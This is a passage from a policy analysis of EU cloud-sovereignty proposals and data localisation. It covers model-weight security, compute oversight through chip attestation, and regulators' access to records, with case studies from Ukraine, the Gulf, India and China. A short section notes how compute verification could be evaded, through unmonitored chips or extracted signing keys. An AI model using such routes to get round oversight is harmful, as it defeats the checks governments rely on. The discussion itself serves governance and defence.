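Frontier developers would have no duties under these rules. A company that rented 30,000 chips in Finland to train a model could use an unrecognised provider, which would need to apply for recognition only if it wanted public customers. A developer with its own data centre would not need a recognised service either. Companies in critical sectors could assess their own cloud use voluntarily, and the Commission could make these assessments compulsory in special circumstances. The Commission also expects regulated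 industries to copy the public sector's requirements over time. Even then, the requirements would cover a company's dependence on its cloud provider, not what it trains there.

### Audits and inspections

At level 1, a provider would assess itself and publish a statement that it met the criteria. The authority in its home member state would check the evidence, but statements by small and medium-sized firms would count automatically. For the higher levels, the provider would hire an independent auditor. To limit conflicts of interest, the auditor could not have sold the provider related services in the previous year, and its fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all relevant data and premises, and an auditor would review the findings every year.

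The home authority would have 60 days to assess an application, and authorities in the other member states another 60 to object. If the home authority stood by its decision despite an objection, the objecting authority could ask the Commission for a binding ruling. Recognition would then be valid throughout the EU.

Much of an auditor's work would be tracing who controls the provider. The European Commission suggests examining everyone with at least 5% of the provider's capital or votes, along with loans and long-term contracts that might give someone similar influence. The American proposal of January 2024 would instead have required providers to investigate their customers and anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer. A European auditor could therefore identify all of a provider's owners without learning who had rented its largest cluster.

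From level 2 upwards, one criterion would bar foreign companies from training or fine-tuning their AI systems on data generated by the use of the service. Checking this would bring auditors closer to AI development. As evidence, they could ask for diagrams showing where AI systems connect to customer data, records of where the provider builds and tests its models, and documents listing a model's training sources. Someone investigating a dangerous model would want some of the same documents, but the auditor would use them to check where public data had gone, and would have no reason to add up the training compute or test whether the model attacks other computers.

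Article 26 of the European Commission's text would also let authorities demand information, inspect business premises, copy records and question staff. This is more physical access than the AI Act gives the Commission. Authorities could order a provider to end an infringement and impose fines. However, they could use these powers only for their work on recognising cloud services, and only to investigate suspected breaches of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would not include training a model without adequate safeguards.

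An authority also could not enforce the rules just because the machines were in its country. Only the member state where the provider has its head office or registered office, and runs its finances and operations, could do so. If a provider with its main establishment in Dublin ran a cluster in Frankfurt, a German authority that suspected a breach would have to ask its Irish counterpart to act. The Irish authority would have two months to reply, or longer if it needed more information, and by then a 100-day training run would be more than half over.

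The Commission's explanatory memorandum leaves the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights to the AI Act, which it says "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The new proposal's definition of a cloud service includes online access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. As a result, the EU would have one set of officials who could inspect cloud providers' buildings and another who could test models. Legislators could let the cloud inspectors pass on signs of an unreported training run to the officials who enforce the AI Act. That would be a small amendment, but inspectors would still visit only providers that want public-sector customers.

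### Could an American provider report training runs to Washington?

Suppose an American company's European subsidiary offers a level 2 service, and the United States adopts a rule like the one it proposed in January 2024. The parent would have to report foreign customers who train very large models, and would need information from the subsidiary to do so. Level 2 would require the subsidiary to prevent access to "customer data" by a foreign state or company. Whether the company could obey both rules depends mainly on who counts as a customer.

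Customer data under the European rules includes metadata and telemetry, so it would probably include much of what the American report would contain, such as the customer's name and the dates and size of the run. Annex III, which describes the evidence for audits, also mentions records of who used the service and when.

Annex III defines a customer as a public sector body with a contract for the service. Under that definition, the subsidiary could report a private developer's training run without disclosing any protected data. But the definition applies only to Annex III, which is indicative. Annex II sets the criteria and does not define the term, so an auditor might count every user of the service as a customer. The narrow reading seems more natural, because the levels exist to protect public bodies. A cautious provider could also offer private developers a separate, unrecognised service,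 since authorities would recognise individual services rather than whole companies.

The conflict would be unavoidable if the training customer were a public body, such as a national research institute renting a large cluster. The institute is a customer on either reading, and the American rule would treat it as foreign. Under Annex III, auditors should look for evidence that a foreign-controlled provider is legally, technically and operationally unable to comply with a foreign request for customer data. They should also check that the provider would refuse the request and inform the public body. If the separation worked, the American parent would not have the information to report.

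American export controls could cause a wider problem. At level 2, a foreign parent may not make the provider comply with sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures unless they are "legitimate" under EU or national law. This clause covers all of the provider's conduct, so a narrow definition of "customer" would not help. If the US government ordered the parent to stop Chinese developers from using the provider's chips, the provider could comply and still meet level 2 only if European authorities accepted the order as legitimate. The proposal does not explain how they should decide.

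A European-owned provider with an American subsidiary would face a milder version of the reporting problem. Auditors would check that the subsidiary had no access to European customer data and that it passed any foreign government's request to the European company for legal assessment. American officials could still learn about training on the subsidiary's own chips in the United States.

The reporting conflict is hypothetical for now, since the American proposal never took effect. Parliament and the Council could remove most of the conflict by putting the definition of a customer into Annex II. They could also let providers tell a foreign authority, if the EU had an agreement with it, who is training a large model and how much compute the run uses, without disclosing the customer's data. Otherwise, a provider could have to keep a public body's training run secret from American officials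 even though no European official had checked it either.

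## Does localisation make AI compute more secure?

Governments often justify localisation rules on security grounds. The EU's proposed assurance levels, for example, assume that European premises, staff and owners will keep outsiders away from public data. An AI data centre has to protect the personal data that customers send to a model, often the model's weights, and the service that customers depend on. A localisation rule can help with one of these and harm another. A hospital's records may be safer from a foreign court on a local company's servers, but if every copy is in the same city, a single attack could destroy them all. David Eaves, who writes on digital government at eaves.ca, uses a grid to compare ways of storing data against the threats to it. He finds that no option covers every threat and recommends using several at once.

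### Personal data

The strongest security argument for localisation is that it protects data from foreign legal demands, although laws like the CLOUD Act make that protection depend more on which provider holds the data than on where it is stored. A government can also more easily vet staff who live in its territory and prosecute them if they steal data.

In a survey reported in Kiteworks' *Data Sovereignty Risks*, 33% of 286 professionals in Canada, Europe and the Middle East said their organisation had had a "sovereignty-related incident" in the past year. But Kiteworks sells data-security products, and the figure doesn't show that storing data locally would have prevented any of the incidents.

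Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, make the most systematic argument that localisation weakens security. They consider "hard" localisation, which forbids companies to send the data abroad. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed security specialists, and read about 200 comments on draft EU guidance of November 2020 about data transfers. Roughly a quarter of the commenters warned that the guidance would lead to localisation in practice. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also examined how a ban on moving personal data across borders would affect each of the 14 security controls in the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard for managing information security.

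They concluded that 13 of the 14 controls would suffer, all except physical security, since guards and locks are local anyway. Security teams use personal data constantly, because user names, device numbers and records of who opened which file can all identify a person. Under hard localisation, a manager abroad could not review who has access to a system or check which local employees had completed their security training. Specialists abroad could not examine the traces of a break-in. A company that passes security monitoring between time zones would need night shifts in each country instead. It also could not keep a backup abroad in case of an earthquake or a war.

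The harm depends on how many countries have such rules. If only the EU did, a company could move its security team to Europe and send data there from everywhere else. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call this the "black hole effect". If India also had such a rule, no team in either place could lawfully see the whole network. The harm also depends on the size of the country. China can support many data centres and its own security industry, while a small country may struggle to support one first-rate data centre.

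The count of 13 out of 14 measures how many parts of security work localisation affects, but not how severely. A control counts as harmed whether the result is some extra paperwork or an undetected theft. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also acknowledge that localisation can both help and harm security. Extra backups, for instance, protect against loss but give thieves more copies to steal. Legislators could avoid much of the harm by exempting security data, and Swire and Kennedy-Mayo propose such exceptions, for example to let local staff refer a difficult case to experts abroad. Microsoft, which sells cloud and security services across borders, was among the funders.

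### Pooling threat data

Defenders detect many attacks by comparing small signs from many networks. An unusual login in Warsaw may not look like an attack until someone notices the same address in Denver and Osaka. Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024) examined how localisation would affect this work in *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*. In their model, as Swire describes it in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* (May 2026), halving the number of sensors more than doubles the average time needed to detect an attack. If detection depended only on one sensor happening to notice the attack, halving the sensors would just double the time. The extra delay is presumably because a defender with less data also finds it harder to tell an attack from ordinary noise.

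Swire argues that such delays matter more now that AI systems can find software flaws and write attacks. According to a Cloud Security Alliance report he cites, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025, and attackers now have a working attack about 20 hours after discovery. A security team that waits two days for a lawyer to approve a data transfer may therefore be too late.

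However, localisation rules only stop data from leaving a country. Defenders inside can still read threat reports from abroad, as long as other countries let their data out and foreign partners keep sharing despite getting little in return. A country acting alone may therefore lose less than half its sensors. One of the paper's co-authors is a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, which sells threat detection to customers worldwide.

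The best empirical test so far supports neither side. American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026) summarises a study in which William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr built a global dataset of localisation laws and compared countries with and without them. They found that the laws had no discernible effect on the likelihood of breaches, and that countries with them were just as vulnerable to data theft and disruptive attacks.

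This weakens governments' claim that localisation improves security. It also suggests that the harms Swire and Kennedy-Mayo describe are modest in practice, or that companies find ways around them. Neither conclusion is certain, because victims don't report every breach, and governments that already face many attacks may be more likely to pass localisation laws. The study compares whole countries, so it can't show how a localisation rule would affect a few heavily guarded AI clusters.

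### Model weights

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. The usual standard for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The table lists RAND's levels, with a rough assessment of what a data centre's location might add.

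| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | What location might add |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Almost nothing, since they attack over the internet |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Very little |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and dishonest employees | Easier background checks and prosecution of staff |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Help from the host country's counter-intelligence service |
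| SL5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority | State protection of the site, if the host is friendly |

It is unclear which levels developers meet. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers don't state their level publicly anywhere, and offers only an estimate. SL5 is probably still some way off. In an essay for the American think tank IFP, RAND authors have proposed a national sprint to reach it. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. The standard describes the attackers in question as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

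Most of the differences between security levels have little to do with which country the data centre is in. A developer has to check the hardware it buys, monitor connections out of the cluster, and limit how many people and programs can read the weights. It can do all of this in Texas or Finland. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so over networks, so their physical location did not contain them.

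Location matters more when the host government might steal the weights. A data centre can keep out spies, but not soldiers acting on government orders, so a developer that fears a particular state should keep its weights out of that state's territory. But this is a reason to choose the host country carefully, and a localisation rule takes away that choice. If the Chinese government, for example, required an American developer to keep weights in China, the developer would probably see the rule itself as a threat to the weights' security.

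Data rules can also indirectly increase the risk that model weights are stolen. Localisation attracts mainly inference, and a developer that answers requests in ten countries has to put a copy of the weights in each. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance per year of having its weights stolen (an invented figure). With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The real increase may be smaller, since developers already put copies near customers for speed, or larger, if the extra sites have smaller and less experienced security teams.

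The findings about personal data apply here too. Suppose an employee in Frankfurt starts copying unusually large files from a server that holds model weights. The log of this activity contains the employee's user name, which EU law treats as personal data. Under hard localisation, the developer's main security team in San Francisco could not see the log, although the stolen weights would cross the border in minutes.

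Developers also have to protect the knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways this knowledge can leak and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. A developer can confine weights to one building, but according to RAND, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rule that kept every chip and file inside a country would not stop an engineer from taking it abroad.

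### Ukraine's data move

The best argument for localisation on continuity grounds is that a foreign government can't switch off a service it has no power over. Other governments worry about events like Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, after the reported order from the Commerce Department. A country with its own chips and copy of a model could have kept its service running. But if everything is kept in one country, a disruption there can interrupt the service.

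Ukraine faced this problem in the winter of 2021–22. Its law required some government and private data to stay on servers in the country. In December 2021 the president signed a law on public registers that, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, risked banning the processing of Ukrainians' personal data abroad. Parliament planned to undo this with a separate cloud services law. It passed legislation letting government and private data move to the cloud only a week before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Baker McKenzie had said the draft cloud law would take effect six months after publication, so the ministries probably needed emergency permission as well.

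On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials to plan the move. They used Snowballs, rugged suitcase-sized storage devices, which reached Kyiv on the third day of the war, according to Babel's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data*. Amazon says it moved 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from 27 ministries and dozens of universities and companies. Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* adds that the company had counted 61 government migrations by then and expected more. These figures all come from Amazon, which benefits from the publicity.

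Some of the records, such as the land register, mattered for more than day-to-day services. Liam Maxwell, who leads Amazon's work with governments, told the Los Angeles Times (*Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, 2022) that invaders throughout history had "parceled out the land to their chums". A copy of the register abroad makes it easier to prove after an invasion who owned a house.

Ukraine has since replaced its improvised wartime arrangements with regular rules. Providers could not complete registration during the first years of the war because the government had not approved all the requirements, according to Chambers' *Peculiarities of cloud service operations in Ukraine*. In February 2025 the government adopted a procedure for cloud services that handle state data, including requirements for providers and a model contract, as Asters' *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services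 in Ukraine* explains.

A country could move a model's weights abroad even more easily. Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the Ukrainian shipment was more than 12,000 times as large. But the chips would stay behind, so a government that lost a cluster would need spare capacity in another country, as well as a backup, to restore its AI service. Each backup of secret weights also adds a copy that must be guarded.

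### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

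Amazon divides each cloud region into several "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling. If one fails, the others take over. The Emirati region has three zones and the attack disabled two, so the usual protection against a fire or power cut was not enough. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption.

Amazon urged customers to move their work elsewhere and restore it from backups in other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). A customer whose data had to stay in the Emirates could not lawfully have kept a backup abroad. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that the Emirati government, which generally has strict rules on domestic companies' data, let some organisations move data abroad after the attack (republished by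 Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*). Ukraine also relaxed its rules because of a war, but did so a week before it was attacked.

Any such permission came too late for some customers. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that some data in both countries was permanently lost. It is unclear how much of that data the law had required customers to keep there, since some may not have paid for a second copy. More than six months after the attack, over 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored five in each.

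The attack can also be used to argue for local providers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. If that was the reason, Bahraini customers suffered because of their provider's nationality, and a purely local company might not have been attacked. But an enemy could just as easily target a local data centre because the government relies on it.

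Large AI clusters are bigger and more expensive targets than the sites Iran hit. According to the Journal, each gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more, so the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI, which Emirati and American officials had presented as the campus's first tenant, had not signed a lease by September. Officials have discussed building underground and placing anti-drone defences nearby. The attacks have made building in the Gulf more expensive, but Amazon and Microsoft still plan to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026.

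### Keeping the provider out

A customer can also protect its data with customer-held keys. It encrypts the files on the provider's disks and keeps the key in its own building, so a court order to the provider yields only scrambled data. Chips normally have to decrypt data before they can work on it, though, so someone who controls the machine could copy the decrypted data from memory. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Swire and Kennedy-Mayo found that even the most sophisticated organisations had made little use of it.

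Confidential computing protects data while the chips are working on it. The processor sets aside part of its memory, blocks the machine's operator from reading it, and encrypts whatever leaves it. When a job starts, the processor computes a short digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in. The customer sends the key that unlocks the data only after checking the signature and confirming that the fingerprint matches that of the software it approved. This check is called attestation. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-centre chips since the H100.

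These methods may do more to protect a European hospital's files from American courts than moving the files from an American company's servers in Virginia to the same company's servers in Frankfurt. They don't protect continuity of service, because a provider that can't read a job can still switch it off.

They also reduce what an authority can learn. The provider keeps its billing records, but it can no longer inspect code or data when a court orders it to. It may also lose some measurements of chip activity, because these can reveal what a job is doing. The host country loses more, because its police could not read the machines they seized and would need the developer's help to find out what a run was for.

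Attestation may let the authority learn that a training run has passed a compute threshold without seeing any code, data or weights. The chips in a cluster could keep signed counts of their operations, and an approved program could add them up and release a single statement, for example that a certain developer's job had passed 10^26 FLOP on 12 March. The developer could similarly prove that it had run an agreed set of safety tests on a particular model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough version in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors could later rerun a small part of the training to check that the logged training produced those weights.

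These methods would cover only participating chips, so a developer could train on others. The authority would also have to trust the chip maker, which for most countries is a foreign company. Finally, a chip's owner has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to it. Researchers with physical access have already extracted secret keys from some confidential-computing hardware, and someone with a stolen key could sign false statements.

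Location matters for physical inspection. An authority can check a signed statement from anywhere, but someone has to visit the data centre to confirm that the chips are there, that nobody has opened them, and that the site has no undeclared chips. An agreement on inspections could let foreign officials do this without moving any data or chips.

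## Does localisation give regulators better access to the records they need?

There seems to be no public case of an authority using a localisation rule to supervise a frontier training run. Financial supervisors, however, have argued for years about where companies should keep their records. Like AI authorities, they need information that a private company holds, often in another country, and that the company or its government may not want to give them. India's central bank tried to solve this problem by requiring payment companies to store their data in India. In China, by contrast, American audit inspectors went more than a decade without full access to the records they needed.

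### India's payment data

In *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), a circular of 6 April, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) ordered companies to store payment data only in India. Some companies kept it abroad, and the RBI wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to it, including data held by their contractors and other intermediaries. Companies had six months to comply and until the end of 2018 to send the RBI a board-approved report in which outside auditors certified that they had done so.

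The Reserve Bank of India's later question-and-answer document, *Storage of Payment System Data*, lists the data companies must keep under the rule: customers' names, phone numbers and tax numbers, their account details, their PINs and passwords, and the time, amount, origin and destination of each payment. A company that processes a payment abroad must delete the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day of processing, whichever is shorter. The main exception is for payments that cross India's border, where a copy of the domestic part may also stay abroad.

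The RBI enforced the rule slowly but firmly. In July 2021, almost three years after the deadline, it ordered Mastercard to stop taking on new customers in India. It lifted the order on 16 June 2022, citing Mastercard's "satisfactory compliance" (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). Diners Club had received a similar order in April 2021 (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd*).

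The announcements show that the companies obeyed the storage rule, but nobody outside the RBI can tell from them whether supervisors' access improved. The announcements don't show how often supervisors asked for data, how long companies took to reply or whether any refused, either before 2018 or since. Access probably became somewhat faster, since an inspector in Mumbai no longer has to wait for a foreign office to send a file. But data stored in India can still be hard to use, for example if only engineers abroad know how to read it.

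The RBI's power over Mastercard also didn't depend on where the data was. Indian law lets the RBI authorise and direct payment systems, and it used that power to stop Mastercard from adding customers while the company was still breaking the storage rule. It could presumably have used the same threat to demand direct access to records in another country, since most companies would rather grant that access than go eleven months without new customers.

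Local storage helps regulators most when this kind of threat fails. A company may be bankrupt or have decided to leave the country anyway, or a foreign law may forbid it to hand over what it stores abroad. If the data is in India, Indian officials can go through the courts to get it from the servers, without the company's cooperation or another government's help.

The rule makes access harder for other regulators. A company may share payment data with an overseas regulator only if the nature or origin of the payment requires it and the RBI approves. Before 2018, a foreign supervisor could have asked a company from its own country for Indian payment data stored at headquarters. Now the company must delete the copy at headquarters within a day, and the supervisor has to persuade the RBI to allow access.

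### Chinese audit records

Companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor to check their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created, inspects the auditors. Its inspectors mainly read audit work papers, in which auditors record what they tested and what evidence they found. The inspectors work in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade they couldn't carry out full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong.

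The companies and their auditors refused to produce documents, with the support of the Chinese authorities. They cited laws on state secrets and national security, according to Akin Gump's *Navigating the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. In the PCAOB's account of the negotiations, quoted in Flook (2021), *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, the Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing work papers before the PCAOB saw them and on giving access only under a cooperation agreement. Other countries had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had made workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, so the records' location abroad did not in itself prevent access. In the PCAOB's view, China kept taking positions that prevented it from completing an agreement or made an existing one useless.

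These audits covered companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total. The PCAOB (2021) counted 191 public companies with audit reports signed by 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in the 13 months to September 2021.

Congress responded with the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021), which became law in December 2020. Each year, the PCAOB had to decide whether a foreign authority's position prevented it from inspecting auditors "completely". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would then identify the companies that used the affected auditors. After three such years in a row, it would ban trading in their shares on American markets. Because the penalty fell on the auditors' clients, some very large Chinese companies had a strong reason to want their government to compromise.

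The PCAOB made its first adverse finding in December 2021, so a third could have followed by the end of 2023. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of that day sets out the conditions for complete access:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
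- Inspectors see complete work papers and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

In a statement reproduced by CCH (2022), Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, listed a further condition, that the PCAOB could pass information to the SEC.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately included kinds that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They asked for copies of documents halfway through and again at the end to see whether the transfers would arrive on time, which they did. Yiu, in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit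 records*, reports that Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, and that about 170 companies had faced delisting.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its adverse findings. It credited the American law, which it would have an interest in praising, but the timing supports that explanation. More than ten years of negotiation had failed, and China agreed about 20 months after the law passed. China may have had other reasons to want its companies to stay in New York.

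The inspections also found problems that were not disclosed in the reports investors relied on, and that nobody on the American side could have known about while the records were inaccessible. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. In each of the seven, its staff believed that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks audits partly by risk, so these rates don't describe Chinese audits in general, and it said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results.

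Gensler said only that China had complied "at least in 2022", and the PCAOB can make a new adverse finding at any time if access gets worse. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* that the PCAOB revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong auditor in July 2026 over six audits. This suggests that oversight of Hong Kong firms continues, but one case is weak evidence about access to large firms on the mainland.

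The records started out in China both before and after the agreement, so the change was that the Chinese government permitted access. Their location still mattered in the earlier years, because it put the auditors under Chinese secrecy law and let China refuse for so long. For AI oversight, the case suggests that keeping records in a country gives that country a veto over foreign access, and that a foreign authority can sometimes overcome the veto if it controls something valuable, such as a stock market. The EU has similar leverage over developers that want European customers. A small country lacks that leverage, so it might reasonably see local storage as its only sure way to get records.

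### The North American trade agreement

The United States, Mexico and Canada have agreed to allow localisation only as a fallback when financial regulators lack access to records. Under Article 17.18 of their trade agreement, published by Global Affairs Canada and in force since July 2020, no government may require a foreign financial company to use computers on its territory as a condition of doing business there, as long as the government's financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information the company keeps abroad.

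The agreement doesn't define the four adjectives individually, but an example shows what they probably mean. Suppose an American bank operates in Mexico and keeps its Mexican records in Texas. Access would not be immediate if Mexican regulators had to wait months for an American court, or direct if every request had to go through the American government. It would not be complete if the bank sent summaries without the underlying transactions, or ongoing if it opened its files only once a year. The Chinese authorities' position on audit papers would have failed at least the requirement for direct access.

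If access fails, the regulator must, where practicable, give the bank a reasonable chance to fix the problem before requiring it to use computers in Mexico or another jurisdiction. Allowing another jurisdiction is useful because the country where the data is stored may be the cause of the problem. If the bank had stored the records in a country with strict secrecy laws, moving them to Texas might restore the Mexican regulator's access without a new data centre in Mexico.

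The regulator first judges whether its access is good enough. If the American government thinks Mexico has required the use of local computers without good reason, it can take the dispute to a panel whose chair has experience in financial services law or practice. But no deadline in hours or days defines "immediate" access, so the panel would have a good deal of discretion.

Regulators can require a company to get permission before it stores data only abroad, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Financial services chapter summary*. A regulator could use this requirement to test its access to the data before any problem arises, much as the PCAOB tested China's promises before it withdrew its findings.

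Canada's bank supervisor required companies to keep data in Canada, which conflicted with the new rule (C.D. Howe Institute, 2020), so the agreement gave Canada an extra year to change this practice. Canada was willing to give up its localisation rule for banks in exchange for a right of access, but its acceptance of the agreement doesn't show that its supervisors have since received records as quickly as before.

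A government may also want local storage for reasons unrelated to inspection. When Mexico proposed a localisation rule, ITIF argued in 2021 that it would break both the letter and the spirit of the agreement's financial chapter. ITIF also dismissed the idea that foreign sanctions might cut Mexico's payment system off from the world. Even perfect access for regulators would not address that worry, because an inspector who can read a bank's records in Texas can't keep the bank's payments running if the US government orders them stopped.

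A similar clause for AI might forbid governments to require developers to train domestically, as long as their AI authorities have immediate access to training records. The fallback would have to be different, because a bank can copy its files to another country in days or weeks, while moving 30,000 chips requires a building and about 40 MW of power. It would be more realistic to require a copy of the records on the authority's territory. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples used about 70 million chip-hours. If the provider logged 100 bytes per chip per hour, the full log would take up 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. An authority that only wants these records therefore doesn't need the cluster to be in its country.

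### Laws that block disclosure

Access clauses work only if the country where a company keeps its records allows it to hand them over. Skadden (2021) lists the kinds of law that have hindered the PCAOB around the world, including laws on personal data, state secrets, banking secrecy and commercial secrecy. It also lists gatekeeper laws, under which an auditor may give its work papers to the PCAOB only through a local regulator. India's requirement for RBI approval works in much the same way.

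China's version is Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored in mainland China to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so the article would cover a cloud provider's bills and power measurements as well as a developer's test results.

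Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the law doesn't say which authority can approve a request. A data-centre company in Shanghai that wanted to cooperate with an American investigation might not know whom to ask. It is also unclear whether a civilian AI regulator counts as a law enforcement institution. An office that only collects reports on training runs arguably doesn't, but one that can fine developers might. A cautious company would probably ask for approval in both cases.

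The fine for serious breaches of Article 36 is at most 5 million yuan (about $780,000 at the exchange rate Gibson Dunn uses), much less than the roughly $140 million it would cost to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each. Article 35 of the same law requires the company to cooperate when Chinese police or security agencies lawfully ask for data, so Chinese officials may be able to get a log easily even when sending it to foreign officials would be illegal.

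Article 36 applies to data stored in China, whoever owns it, so a foreign company that moves its records there to comply with a localisation rule also brings them under the blocking law. If the rule requires only that a copy stay in China, the company may still have another copy abroad, which a foreign authority can request instead of the data stored on the mainland. If the rule forbids copies abroad, a foreign authority can lawfully get the records only with the Chinese authorities' approval.

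Article 48 of the GDPR is milder. A foreign court judgment or official decision that requires someone to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only under an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (final version, 5 June 2025) that this rule covers requests from financial regulators and many other kinds of authority.

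Without such an agreement, a company in the EU may still be able to answer a foreign request voluntarily if it has both a legal basis for processing the data and a lawful ground for sending it abroad. The foreign request isn't a legal basis by itself. One lawful ground for the transfer is a Commission decision that the other country protects personal data adequately. Important reasons of public interest can also be a ground, but the Board interprets this narrowly and mainly allows it for occasional transfers. This ground is therefore more likely to cover a single request after an AI incident than a duty to send a foreign authority personal data every month.

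Most of what an AI authority would want first is not personal data. The number of chips a company rented, the hours it used them and the power they drew usually don't relate to an identifiable person. A provider could remove the name of the customer's contact person and send the rest without breaking the GDPR, although a contract or another law might still forbid it. Names matter later, for example when an investigator wants to know which engineer switched off a safety filter.

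The guidelines also don't cover a common way for authorities to get data from abroad. If an American authority asks a company in California for records, and the company asks its Irish subsidiary to send them, Article 48 doesn't apply, because the authority asked a company in its own country. The subsidiary still has to follow the GDPR's general rules on sending personal data abroad. The EU's proposed cloud law could restrict this route further for public bodies' data, since foreign-owned providers at the higher levels would have to keep such data from their parent companies.

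The two blocking laws also differ in how easily a company can avoid them by keeping records abroad. Storing future records outside mainland China can put them beyond the scope of Article 36, although other Chinese rules limit what a company may send out of the country. Moving servers out of Europe helps much less, because the GDPR applies to the activities of a company's European offices even when the processing takes place elsewhere.

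### Which records depend on location?

The lessons from finance apply more to some things an AI authority might want than to others. The table gives a rough judgement for a training run in a rented data centre.

| Record | Who usually has it | What matters more to the host state | What matters more to other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Cloud provider, often at headquarters | Legal access, though a local copy saves time | Legal access to the provider |
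| Chip-hours | Cloud provider | Legal access for the log, location for checking it against the chips | Legal access to the provider, if no law blocks it |
| Power logs | Site operator and electricity utility | Location | Location, so they need the host's help |
| Evaluation results | Developer | Legal access to the developer | Legal access, often through control of a market |
| Model weights | Developer, on the cluster and in backups | Location to seize a copy, legal access to get the keys | Legal access to the developer |

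Access to power logs depends most on location. The electricity meters are at the site or a nearby substation, and the utility is normally a local company that already answers to a local regulator, so the host state can get the logs even if the cloud provider and the developer are foreign and uncooperative. Another country may be able to get a copy if its own company operates the site, but a purely local operator or utility has no reason to obey it. The host doesn't need a data localisation rule to get these logs, because the meters have to be at or near the site.

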